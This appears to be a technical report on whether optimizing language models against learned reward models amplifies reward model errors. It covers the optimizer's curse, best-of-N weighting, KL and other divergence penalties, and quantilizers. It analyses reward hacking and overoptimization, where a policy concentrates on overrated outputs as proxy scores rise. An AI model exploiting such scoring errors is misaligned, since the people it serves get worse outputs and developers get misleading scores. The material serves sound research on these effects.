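# Does concentrating probability on top-scored outputs amplify reward model errors?

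## What does it mean to concentrate probability on top-scored outputs?

A language model assigns a probability to every output it could give for a prompt, and the user reads one sample from that distribution, which researchers call the model's policy. To improve a policy, developers commonly shift probability towards outputs that score well under a reward model, a second learned function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. This number is a proxy score that stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers want. The true reward depends on the task. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests.

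A reward model's error on an output is the proxy score minus the true reward, so a positive error means the model overrates the output. An output can rank at the top because it is good or because its error is large and positive, so a procedure that favours high scores favours overrated outputs as well as good ones. Decision analysts call the general problem the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate.

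### Reward models and where their errors come from

Most reward models are trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see a prompt with two outputs and choose one. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and adjust the parameters so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as accurately as possible.

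The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, relates scores to choices. If one output scores d higher than another, the probability that an annotator prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Measuring error also requires a choice of zero, because subtracting true reward from proxy score makes sense only when both are on the same scale.

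Part of the error comes from the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The team split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out. Shared habits of judgement do more harm here because they don't average out over many comparisons, as random disagreement can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Annotators also pick the longer response more often than the shorter one, which according to *Reward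 Bias Substitution* (2026) leads reward models to treat length as a sign of quality.

Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model, built on the DeBERTa language model, picked the correct answer over a wrong one far more often when the correct answer was padded out. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when that hedge was added to the correct answer.

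These reward models are good by the usual measure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 100 reward models on a benchmark that mostly involves picking the one correct response out of four, where guessing yields 25%. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 across six domains. It scored 98.4 at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but only 66.3 on prompts with an exact constraint, such as a ban on one letter of the alphabet. It was also one of the five models that Fein and colleagues examined.

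### Two ways to optimize against a score

Optimization starts from a reference policy, which is the model before any optimization against the reward model. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

The simpler method is best-of-N. For each prompt, the system draws N outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The language model does not change. N sets the strength of the optimization. At N = 1, the method is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

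Reinforcement learning changes the model instead. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy) makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left to run, this can carry the policy far from anything the reward model met in training, so developers charge a price for distance. Stiennon and colleagues replaced the proxy score of each output with

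proxy score − β × log(probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the reference policy).

With natural logarithms, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was pays 2.3β. Averaged over the outputs of the current policy, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one policy has moved from another. Training therefore seeks the policy with the highest value of

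mean proxy score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more reliable. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same penalty to each token to limit overoptimization, in which true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

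### The weight of an output

The ratio inside that logarithm, called here the weight of an output, is the output's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It describes best-of-N just as well. A weight of 3 means the output has become three times as likely, and a weight of 0 means it is no longer produced. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) write a family of methods as the reference policy multiplied by a weight that typically rises with the proxy score.

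In best-of-N, suppose that a fraction u of reference outputs score below a given output, and ignore ties. Any of the N draws might produce that output, and it wins only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Its weight is therefore N·u^(N−1), a formula that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in general form in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. At N = 64, an output at the 90th percentile of the scores has a weight of about 0.08, one at the 95th percentile about 2.5, one at the 99th about 34, and the very top output 64. Nearly half of all selections then come from the top 1% of the reference policy's outputs. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that a defect confined to the top percentile can determine what users receive while barely changing the averages developers use to grade reward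 models.

Under the KL penalty, an output's weight grows exponentially with its proxy score, and other divergences give other curves. The exponential curve can be close to the best-of-N curve. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study a simplified setting where each token depends only on the previous one and the score is a sum over neighbouring tokens. They show that if N grows exponentially with output length, the per-token KL divergence between the KL-penalized and best-of-N policies shrinks to zero as outputs grow longer.

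The mean of any quantity under the optimized policy also equals the mean, under the reference policy, of that quantity times the weight. Because the weights average 1 under the reference policy, the change in mean error equals the covariance of weight and error among reference outputs. Mean error therefore rises exactly when outputs with higher weights tend to have higher errors. We would expect this because weights follow scores, and overrating an output raises its score. But the covariance can be negative if the best outputs are also the ones that the reward model underrates.

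### Three senses of "amplify"

Every proxy score is a true reward plus an error. The score gain, meaning the rise in mean proxy score from the reference policy to the optimized one, therefore splits exactly into a rise in mean true reward and a rise in mean error. To say that stronger optimization amplifies reward model errors can then mean any of three things:

- (a) the mean error of the chosen outputs grows;
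- (b) error makes up a larger share of the score gain;
- (c) mean true reward falls below a level that weaker optimization had already reached.

The literature uses more than one of these. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) measures a "hacking gap", the mean error of the selected responses, which falls under (a). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reserves "reward hacking" for (c), where optimizing past some threshold of strength lowers true reward below its value at the threshold while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising.

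An invented example shows how much the claims differ. Suppose the reference policy produces four outputs, A, B, C and D, with probability 1/4 each, and their proxy scores are 0, 4, 8 and 12. Mild optimization keeps only C and D, with probability 1/2 each, which gives each a weight of 2. Strong optimization keeps only D, with a weight of 4. In the table, the scores stay fixed and the true rewards vary. Under the reference policy, the mean score and mean true reward are both 6 in every case, so the mean error is 0.

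| True rewards of A, B, C, D | Outputs kept | Mean score | Mean true reward | Mean error | Error's share of score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | C and D | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | D | 12 | 9 | 3 | 50% |
| 2, 5, 8, 9 | C and D | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 2, 5, 8, 9 | D | 12 | 9 | 3 | 50% |
| 3, 5, 10, 6 | C and D | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 3, 5, 10, 6 | D | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

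With true rewards of 3, 5, 7 and 9, mean error climbs from 0 to 2 to 3, so errors are amplified in sense (a). Error makes up half of the score gain at both strengths of optimization, and true reward rises throughout. A developer who optimized harder would get better outputs but would overestimate them by a growing margin. With true rewards of 2, 5, 8 and 9, error's share of the score gain also grows, from 37.5% to 50%. True reward still rises, but by less for each further point of score. Strong optimization does damage only with true rewards of 3, 5, 10 and 6. It discards C, the best of the four outputs, in favour of an overrated D, and true reward drops from 8 back to its starting value of 6.

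If mild optimization has already raised both mean true reward and mean error, and stronger optimization raises the score further, then (c) implies (b) and (b) implies (a). The reverse implications fail, as the table shows, so evidence that the chosen outputs are more overrated than before does not establish that they are worse. The scores alone cannot show which claims hold, because the developer sees the same four numbers and the same score gain, first 4 points and then 6, in all three cases. The cases differ in how true reward changes along the ranking and in how much probability the optimized policy puts on each part of it. The rest of this report covers when each claim holds.

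## Why does the option with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

The optimizer's curse can arise even if no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Their result concerns the error of the chosen option, so it bears most directly on sense (a) of "amplify", growth in mean error.

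### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an analyst has several options with fixed true values and makes a noisy estimate of each one. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the study, the estimates for each option would average out to its true value. An analyst who chose an option before seeing the estimates would not be disappointed on average. Smith and Winkler proved that for the option with the highest estimate, the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which its estimate exceeds its true value, is never negative.

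Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best option. Then

winner's estimate − winner's true value

≥ winner's estimate − best option's true value

≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value.

The first step holds because no option's true value exceeds the best option's, and the second because no estimate exceeds the winner's. The estimates don't affect which option is best, so the last line is the error of an option fixed in advance, which averages zero. The first line must therefore average at least zero.

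Adding back what each step leaves out gives an exact sum:

expected disappointment = average true value lost by missing the best option + average lead of the winner's estimate over the best option's estimate.

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only if no other option ever gets a higher estimate than the best one. If errors sometimes push another option to the top, the analyst should expect to be disappointed.

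### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85. It is proportional to the size of the errors, so a standard deviation of 2 would give 1.7.

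Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 1.3. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N, uses the classical bound that the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N). The gap between the average and the bound closes slowly as N grows, and at 100 options the bound is still 3.03.

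Equal true values are an extreme case because no option is better than the others. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and the same estimation errors as before. A mistake in their simulation made disappointment appear to fall much faster than it does as the true values spread apart. The table shows some of the corrected figures from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

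| Separation Δ | How often the best option wins | Expected disappointment | Figure first printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 1.0, neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error. The best option wins 73% of the time, but expected disappointment is still 0.54, well over half of what it was when the options were all alike. In the sum given above, about 0.32 of this is true value lost in the 27% of cases where a worse option wins, and about 0.22 is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the best option's estimate. The 0.22 equals the figure first printed. Throughout the table, the old figures are close to the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value, but the correct calculation subtracts the winner's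 own true value.

The two quantities are easy to confuse, and researchers use both. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, lists them as rival definitions of the same effect. Only the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value corresponds to the reward model's error on a chosen output.

All these examples have independent errors. When the estimates share an error, picking the highest one leads to less overestimation. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. With independent errors, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. With perfectly correlated errors, both estimates are too high or both are too low, and the average overestimate is zero. Negative correlation makes the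 overestimate larger than it is with independent errors. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, best-of-N therefore does not magnify the error, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

### A disappointing winner may still be the best choice

The theorem is about the winning option's estimated value, not whether the analyst should have picked another option. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says the problem is the naive estimate of what the decision will yield, and that the decision itself may be sound. *Valuing Winners* concludes that a decision maker who wants the best outcome needs to know only which option to choose, and doesn't need an accurate estimate of its value.

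Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, proved that under certain conditions a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. He assumed that true values and errors each follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, that errors are independent of true values, and that all options share the same error distribution, so their estimates are equally reliable. When an estimate is above the average option's value, the expected true value lies between the two. The option with the highest estimate will probably disappoint, but no other estimated option has a higher expected true value. Smith and Winkler's remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards a prior mean, would lower the highest estimate here without changing the ranking.

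When some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a firm knows its current project is worth 100. New projects are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in estimating them also have a standard deviation of 15. A new project estimated at 105 is probably worse than the current one, and the firm should switch only if the estimate exceeds 110.

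Reward model scores often vary in reliability, as the gaps between domains on RewardBench 2 showed. When reliability varies among the outputs for a single prompt, the top-scored output may be both overrated and worse than the runner-up.

### Oil leases, investment projects and hiring

The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about auctions for drilling rights in 1971. Each company estimates the value of the same tract, and companies with high estimates tend to bid high. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winning company is likely to be one that overestimated the tract's value. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modeled this hypothesis formally and found that it held more generally than the engineers had proposed.

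Thaler distinguishes two versions of this winner's curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the second, milder version, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the company may still make a profit. Data on oil leases fit the milder version better. A 1983 study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, but a 1987 reanalysis that used different assumptions about discounting and oil prices found that the companies would have profited. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders in that reanalysis would have earned more by bidding less.

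An experiment that Thaler describes shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, with each jar worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, more than a third too low, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The highest estimate can therefore be too high even when the estimates are unbiased or too low on average.

In 1974 Brown applied the argument about auctions to a single firm choosing among many investment projects. If the firm adopts the few with the highest projected revenue, it will tend to earn less than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects it considered. In 1984 Harrison and March analyzed the general case, which they called "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates their result with a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the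 better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

Best-of-N is more like hiring than like bidding in an oil auction, because one decision maker compares different options and no rival bids up the price. Choosing an overrated output does harm only if a better one was available or if someone relies on its score.

### The curse in best-of-N

In best-of-N, the options are the N outputs drawn from the reference policy, the estimates are their proxy scores, and the disappointment is the error in the returned output's score. If 64 equally good outputs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the returned output will score about 2.3 points above its true reward on average. Raising N from 1 to 64 therefore adds about 2.3 points of error and no true reward, so errors are amplified in sense (a). Sense (b) does not apply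 because error makes up the entire score gain at every N, and sense (c) does not apply because true reward never falls.

The theorem gives only the sign of the mean error, and the error need not keep rising with N. Suppose that 1% of outputs are worth 100 and are scored correctly, while the rest are worth 0 and are equally likely to be overrated or underrated by 1 point. At N = 10, the system usually finds no good outputs and returns an overrated bad one, so the mean error is about 0.9. At N = 1,000, it almost always finds a good output, and the mean error is close to zero.

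Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study judges that give the same output a different score on each call. With such judges, the highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates, N, even when all candidates have the same mean score. Scoring the winner again and reporting only the new score removes this bias. When new scores are unavailable, some of the existing ones can be held back. With three scores per output, Shah and Li choose a winner using two of them and evaluate it with the third, then rotate the roles and average the results. This measures the performance of a system that selects on two scores. For a system that selects on all three, they prove that no formula can give an unbiased estimate for every distribution of scores without a fresh score.

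A second score does not help when the reward model gives an output the same score every time. The error on each output is then fixed, and the only randomness is in which outputs the reference policy produces. The theorem still applies if errors average zero among outputs with the same true reward, and a repeatable bias can meet this condition. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers and underrates short ones, and length is unrelated to quality. The errors cancel among equally good outputs, but best-of-N still favours the long answers, and rescoring them gives the same inflated scores. To detect the error, the developer needs a scorer that does not share it. Shah and Li note that even with a noisy judge, an independent evaluation does not remove any disagreement between the judge's average score and human preference.

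### Learned decision rules

Work on learned decision rules shows how far such repeatable errors can mislead. A typical project trains a model to predict how people would fare under different treatments, uses the predictions to assign each person a treatment, and then reports how much the assignments should improve outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that fitted this pattern. Of these, 53 estimated the benefit from a predictive model's outputs, and 35 used the same model that had determined the assignments. Many defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy.

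Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which a model with a small typical error still leads to a treatment with no benefit. The treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.99 and then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over all strengths. The typical error of the fit is less than 6% of the peak benefit, and the error is concentrated in the top 1% of the range. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses full strength, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data and fitting a separate model for evaluation does not help, since both halves yield the same line.

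The same researchers then simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, under conditions where no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment would achieve. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published work on the problem. The published gains could still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams developed estimates that do not depend on a predictive model, and these supported real gains.

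Correcting the estimate does not by itself produce a better rule, so Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) change the optimization in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. Their method weighs a rule's predicted benefit against its chance of passing a later significance test on separate data. The rule with the best chance of passing stays close to the one that generated the data and makes a small improvement with high confidence. This works much like a penalty on distance from a reference policy, although the purpose here is to make the evaluation reliable.

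### Self-improvement loops

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the top one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection, which gave them a good estimate of the true value.

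The fraction of the winner's measured lead over the average version in its round that is real equals the share of score variance that comes from real differences between versions. The rest of the lead is luck that selection favored. With 16 test questions, the real part was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the setting. Requiring the winner to beat the current version inflates the estimate further when most rewrites are harmful. For example, if a rewrite's true effect is one standard deviation of the noise below zero, its measured effect is unbiased over all tests, but it is overestimated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average in the tests it passes.

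Over whole runs, the final instruction's score on the 16 questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions instead of 16, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that returns the candidate with the best validation score, showed the same pattern. With 16 validation questions, the gain estimated from that score was 38.8 points on TREC, a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the estimated gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

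A larger question set did not reliably produce better instructions. GEPA's real gain on TREC was about 19 points regardless of the set's size, so the curse distorted the reported progress but had little effect on the actual gain. In Hu and Tang's own loops on the same task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256, because noise in the smaller set also led the system to keep worse instructions.

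Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a change, including a Bayesian threshold and a second test on separate questions. Neither beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better. They had more success with an audit, in which they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains.

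## How does the choice of divergence set the weight on top-scored outputs?

An overrated output can do harm only to the extent that the optimized policy produces it, so the harm depends heavily on how much weight the penalty allows on top-scored outputs. KL divergence is the usual penalty, but developers can use other measures of distance from the reference policy, and each gives a different curve of weight against proxy score. A short calculation gives the shape of the curve from the proxy scores, without using true reward.

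### A family of divergences

Most of the alternatives are f-divergences. To define one, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence of a policy from the reference policy is then

mean of f(weight) over the outputs of the reference policy.

If the policy has not changed, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. Weights always average 1 under the reference policy, so for a convex f the divergence is never negative. The table gives five common choices, using the formulas that *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists for language models. The last column is the slope of f, written f′, which determines the best policy.

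| Divergence | f(w) | f′(w) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | w log w | log w + 1 |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 2(w − 1) |
| Reversed KL | −log w | −1/w |
| Jensen–Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | log(2w/(1 + w)) |
| Total variation | half the distance between w and 1 | −1/2 below 1, +1/2 above 1 |

Chi-squared divergence is the mean of the squared weight, minus one. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. Reversed KL swaps the two policies in the definition of KL, so it averages the log of 1/w over the reference policy's outputs.

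Papers name these divergences inconsistently. Wang and colleagues, like most researchers who work on language models, call the usual penalty "reverse KL" and the swapped version "forward KL". Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, call the usual penalty "KL" and the swapped version "reverse KL". Readers can tell which one a paper means from its formula for f. Below, "reversed KL" always means f(w) = −log w.

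Rényi divergences form a second family, indexed by an order α. The Rényi divergence of order α is the log of the mean of w^α under the reference policy, divided by α − 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its special cases: KL as α approaches 1, log(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and the log of the largest weight as α goes to infinity. The divergence never decreases as α increases, so a limit on it at one order also applies at every lower order. Because of the outer logarithm, a Rényi divergence is not an f-divergence. But for orders above 1 it increases with the mean of w^α, so the policy that minimizes it at a given mean score also minimizes the f-divergence built from w^α.

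### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose a policy already maximizes

mean proxy score − β × divergence.

Now move a tiny amount of probability from output A to output B. Per unit of probability moved, the mean score changes by B's score minus A's score, and the penalty changes by β times the difference between f′ at B's weight and f′ at A's weight. If the two changes differed, a move in one direction or the other would improve the policy. They must therefore be equal, so score − β·f′(weight) is the same constant, c, for every output that the policy still produces. Rearranged, this is

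f′(weight) = (score − c)/β,

where c takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because f is convex, f′ does not fall as the weight rises, so a higher score never gets a lower weight.

An output gets zero weight if its score is so low that no positive weight satisfies the equation. Whether this can happen depends on f′ near zero. Under KL and reversed KL, f′ goes to minus infinity as the weight approaches zero, so every output keeps some probability. Under chi-squared, f′(0) is −2, so an output gets zero weight if its score is more than 2β below c. Belousov and Peters derived the general rule for reinforcement learning. For language models, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the version without a cutoff in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*.

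*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradient of a general f-divergence for a single token, and the same algebra holds for whole outputs. During training, the penalty changes the policy exactly as if the developer had subtracted β times the slope, f′(weight), from the score of each sampled output. For KL, the subtracted amount is the log-ratio penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, plus a constant that has no effect because it is the same for every output. Compared with an output whose probability has not changed, one that has become ten times as probable has 18β more subtracted under chi-squared, 2.3β more under KL, and 0.9β more under reversed KL.

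### Exponential, linear and other curves

Solving the equation for each divergence gives the weight as a function of the score.

**KL.** The weight is proportional to e^(score/β). Every additional β points of score multiply it by about 2.7, however high it already is.

With the chi-squared divergence, an output's weight is 1 + (score − c)/(2β), or zero where that is negative. Wherever the weight is positive, each additional point of score adds 1/(2β) to it. If no output has its weight cut to zero, c is the mean score under the reference policy.

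With a **Rényi divergence of order α above 1**, the weight is proportional to (score − t)^(1/(α − 1)) above a threshold t and zero below it. The weight grows as the square of the distance from the threshold at order 1.5, linearly at order 2, and as the square root at order 3. As the order falls towards 1, the curve approaches the exponential for KL. Hsu and colleagues use orders between 1 and 2, under the name Tsallis divergence, to move between exponential and linear weights according to how each prompt's scores are spread.

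With reversed KL, the weight is β/(c − score), where c is greater than the highest score. Multiplying both sides by c − score and averaging shows that c equals β plus the optimized policy's mean score. An output with this mean score therefore keeps its old probability, and the weight rises increasingly steeply as the score approaches c.

With **total variation**, the slope f′ takes only two values, so probability changes abruptly with score. Outputs that score more than β below the top output lose all their probability to it, and outputs in between keep theirs.

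The cutoff under chi-squared gives some outputs zero weight, so methods that infer scores from a policy's weights can't recover the scores of those outputs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a KL term to half the chi-squared divergence. The resulting weights are close to exponential for low-scored outputs and close to linear for high-scored ones. If true rewards span a range R and the policy optimizes them directly, its largest weight is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, it can approach e^(R/β). When R is 10β, these figures are 11 and about 22,000. The paper's guarantees against overoptimization depend on this slower growth.

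### A cap on the weight: quantilizers

As the order α of a Rényi divergence goes to infinity, the power 1/(α − 1) goes to zero and the weight curve flattens into a step, with equal weight on every output above the threshold and none on those below it.

The same result follows directly from the definition of the infinite-order divergence, which is the log of the largest weight. Limiting it means that no output may become more than W times as likely as under the reference policy. The highest mean score under this cap comes from giving weight W to the top-scored output, then to the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The policy then samples only from the top 1/W of the reference policy's outputs (the top 10% if W = 10) and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged.

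In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule as a safer alternative to maximization and named a system that follows it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market. The risk of causing a crash would not affect a maximizer's choice, because its utility function leaves crashes out. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of an ordinary trader's actions can make any particular action at most ten times as likely as it was for the trader. Within that top 10%, a higher score does not make an action more likely.

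Flat weights also have a drawback, because a cutoff can discard good options that the scores underrate. Belousov and Peters compared orders from strongly negative to strongly positive on simulated tasks in which each new policy became the reference for the next update. At high orders, learning sometimes failed to reach the best policy because an overly pessimistic estimate had cut a good action's probability to zero. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero in later updates. In their grid-world tasks, the most reliable orders lay between 0 (reverse KL in their numbering) and 1 (KL).

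### Five outputs, five policies

The same β constrains a policy by different amounts under different divergences, so a fair comparison holds the mean proxy score fixed across policies. Suppose the reference policy produces five outputs with probability 0.2 each, and their proxy scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a mean of 2. Each row of the table shows the policy that raises the mean to 3 with the smallest possible divergence from the reference policy.

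| Divergence | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, infinite order | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Reversed KL | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

All five policies have the same score gain and differ only in how they shift probability to get it. The quantilizer drops the two worst outputs and gives the other three equal probability. Under chi-squared, probability rises with score in equal steps of 0.10. Under KL, each output is about 1.76 times as likely as the one below it. Total variation takes all the probability from the bottom output and a third from the next one, and moves it to the top output. The constraint on the mean matters here because a total variation penalty with a fixed β would usually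 skip a mean of 3. The mean is 2.8 for β between 3 and 4, and 3.4 for β between 2 and 3.

If the top-scored output is the overrated one, the last column also ranks the divergences by how much error they add. An error of 1 point on that output alone would add 0.33 to the mean error under the quantilizer and 0.52 under reversed KL. If the error were instead on the output that scores 2, the quantilizer would do worst, adding 0.33 compared with 0.12 under reversed KL. A divergence that limits the probability of the top output reduces the effect of errors there, but it puts more probability on other outputs, where errors then have more effect.

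The differences would be much smaller for a weaker push. If the mean score only has to reach 2.1, the top output's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.2200 under chi-squared, 0.2205 under KL and 0.2210 under reversed KL. Belousov and Peters explain that any smooth f is close to a parabola near a weight of 1, and a parabola is the chi-squared case, so for small steps all these penalties lead to nearly the same linear weights. Total variation is an exception because it has a kink at 1.

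### Why rare outputs separate the divergences

In the example, no weight can exceed 5, because each output starts with a probability of 0.2. A language model's outputs often start with far lower probabilities, so their weights can be enormous. At such weights, the penalty for concentrating probability depends on how fast f grows.

Suppose one output has a reference probability of one in a million and all other outputs share a lower score. If the best policy returns the rare output half the time, that output has a weight of 500,000 and everything else has a weight of about 0.5. This requires a score gap of β times the difference between f′ at these two weights.

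| Divergence | Gap in score needed |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | about 1,000,000β |
| KL | 13.8β |
| Reversed KL | 2.0β |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.1β |
| Total variation | β |

The figures for KL and reversed KL are comparable because both penalize small changes in weight equally at the same β. Chi-squared penalizes them twice as much, so its comparable figure would be about 500,000β. Under total variation, no weight moves until the gap exceeds β, and then all of it moves to the rare output.

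The spread depends on how fast f′ grows with the weight and whether it has a ceiling. Under chi-squared, f′ grows in proportion to the weight, so each further increase in the rare output's probability carries a larger penalty than the last. Under KL, f′ grows only with the logarithm of the weight, and under the other three it has a ceiling. Reversed KL's penalty for making an output more likely, compared with leaving it alone, is at most β. If a reward model overrates one rare output by a few multiples of β, that output gets most of the probability under reversed KL but stays rare under chi-squared.

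Under KL and reversed KL, a small scoring error also changes an output's weight more when that weight is already high. Wu and colleagues point out that the effect of a score error on the policy depends on f as well as on the error, and they use this sensitivity to choose which outputs annotators should compare. For a rare output, whose score hardly affects c, the weight rises with score at a rate of weight/β under KL, 1/(2β) under chi-squared and weight²/β under reversed KL. At a weight of 10, overrating the output by a further 0.01β adds about 0.1 to its weight under KL, 0.005 under chi-squared and 1 under reversed KL.

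### What "mass-covering" means here

Reversed KL only weakly limits the probability of top-scored outputs, even though researchers often describe it as the gentler option that preserves diversity. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it "mode-covering" because it penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to outputs that the reference policy supports. Wang and colleagues call it "mass covering" and the usual KL "mode-seeking".

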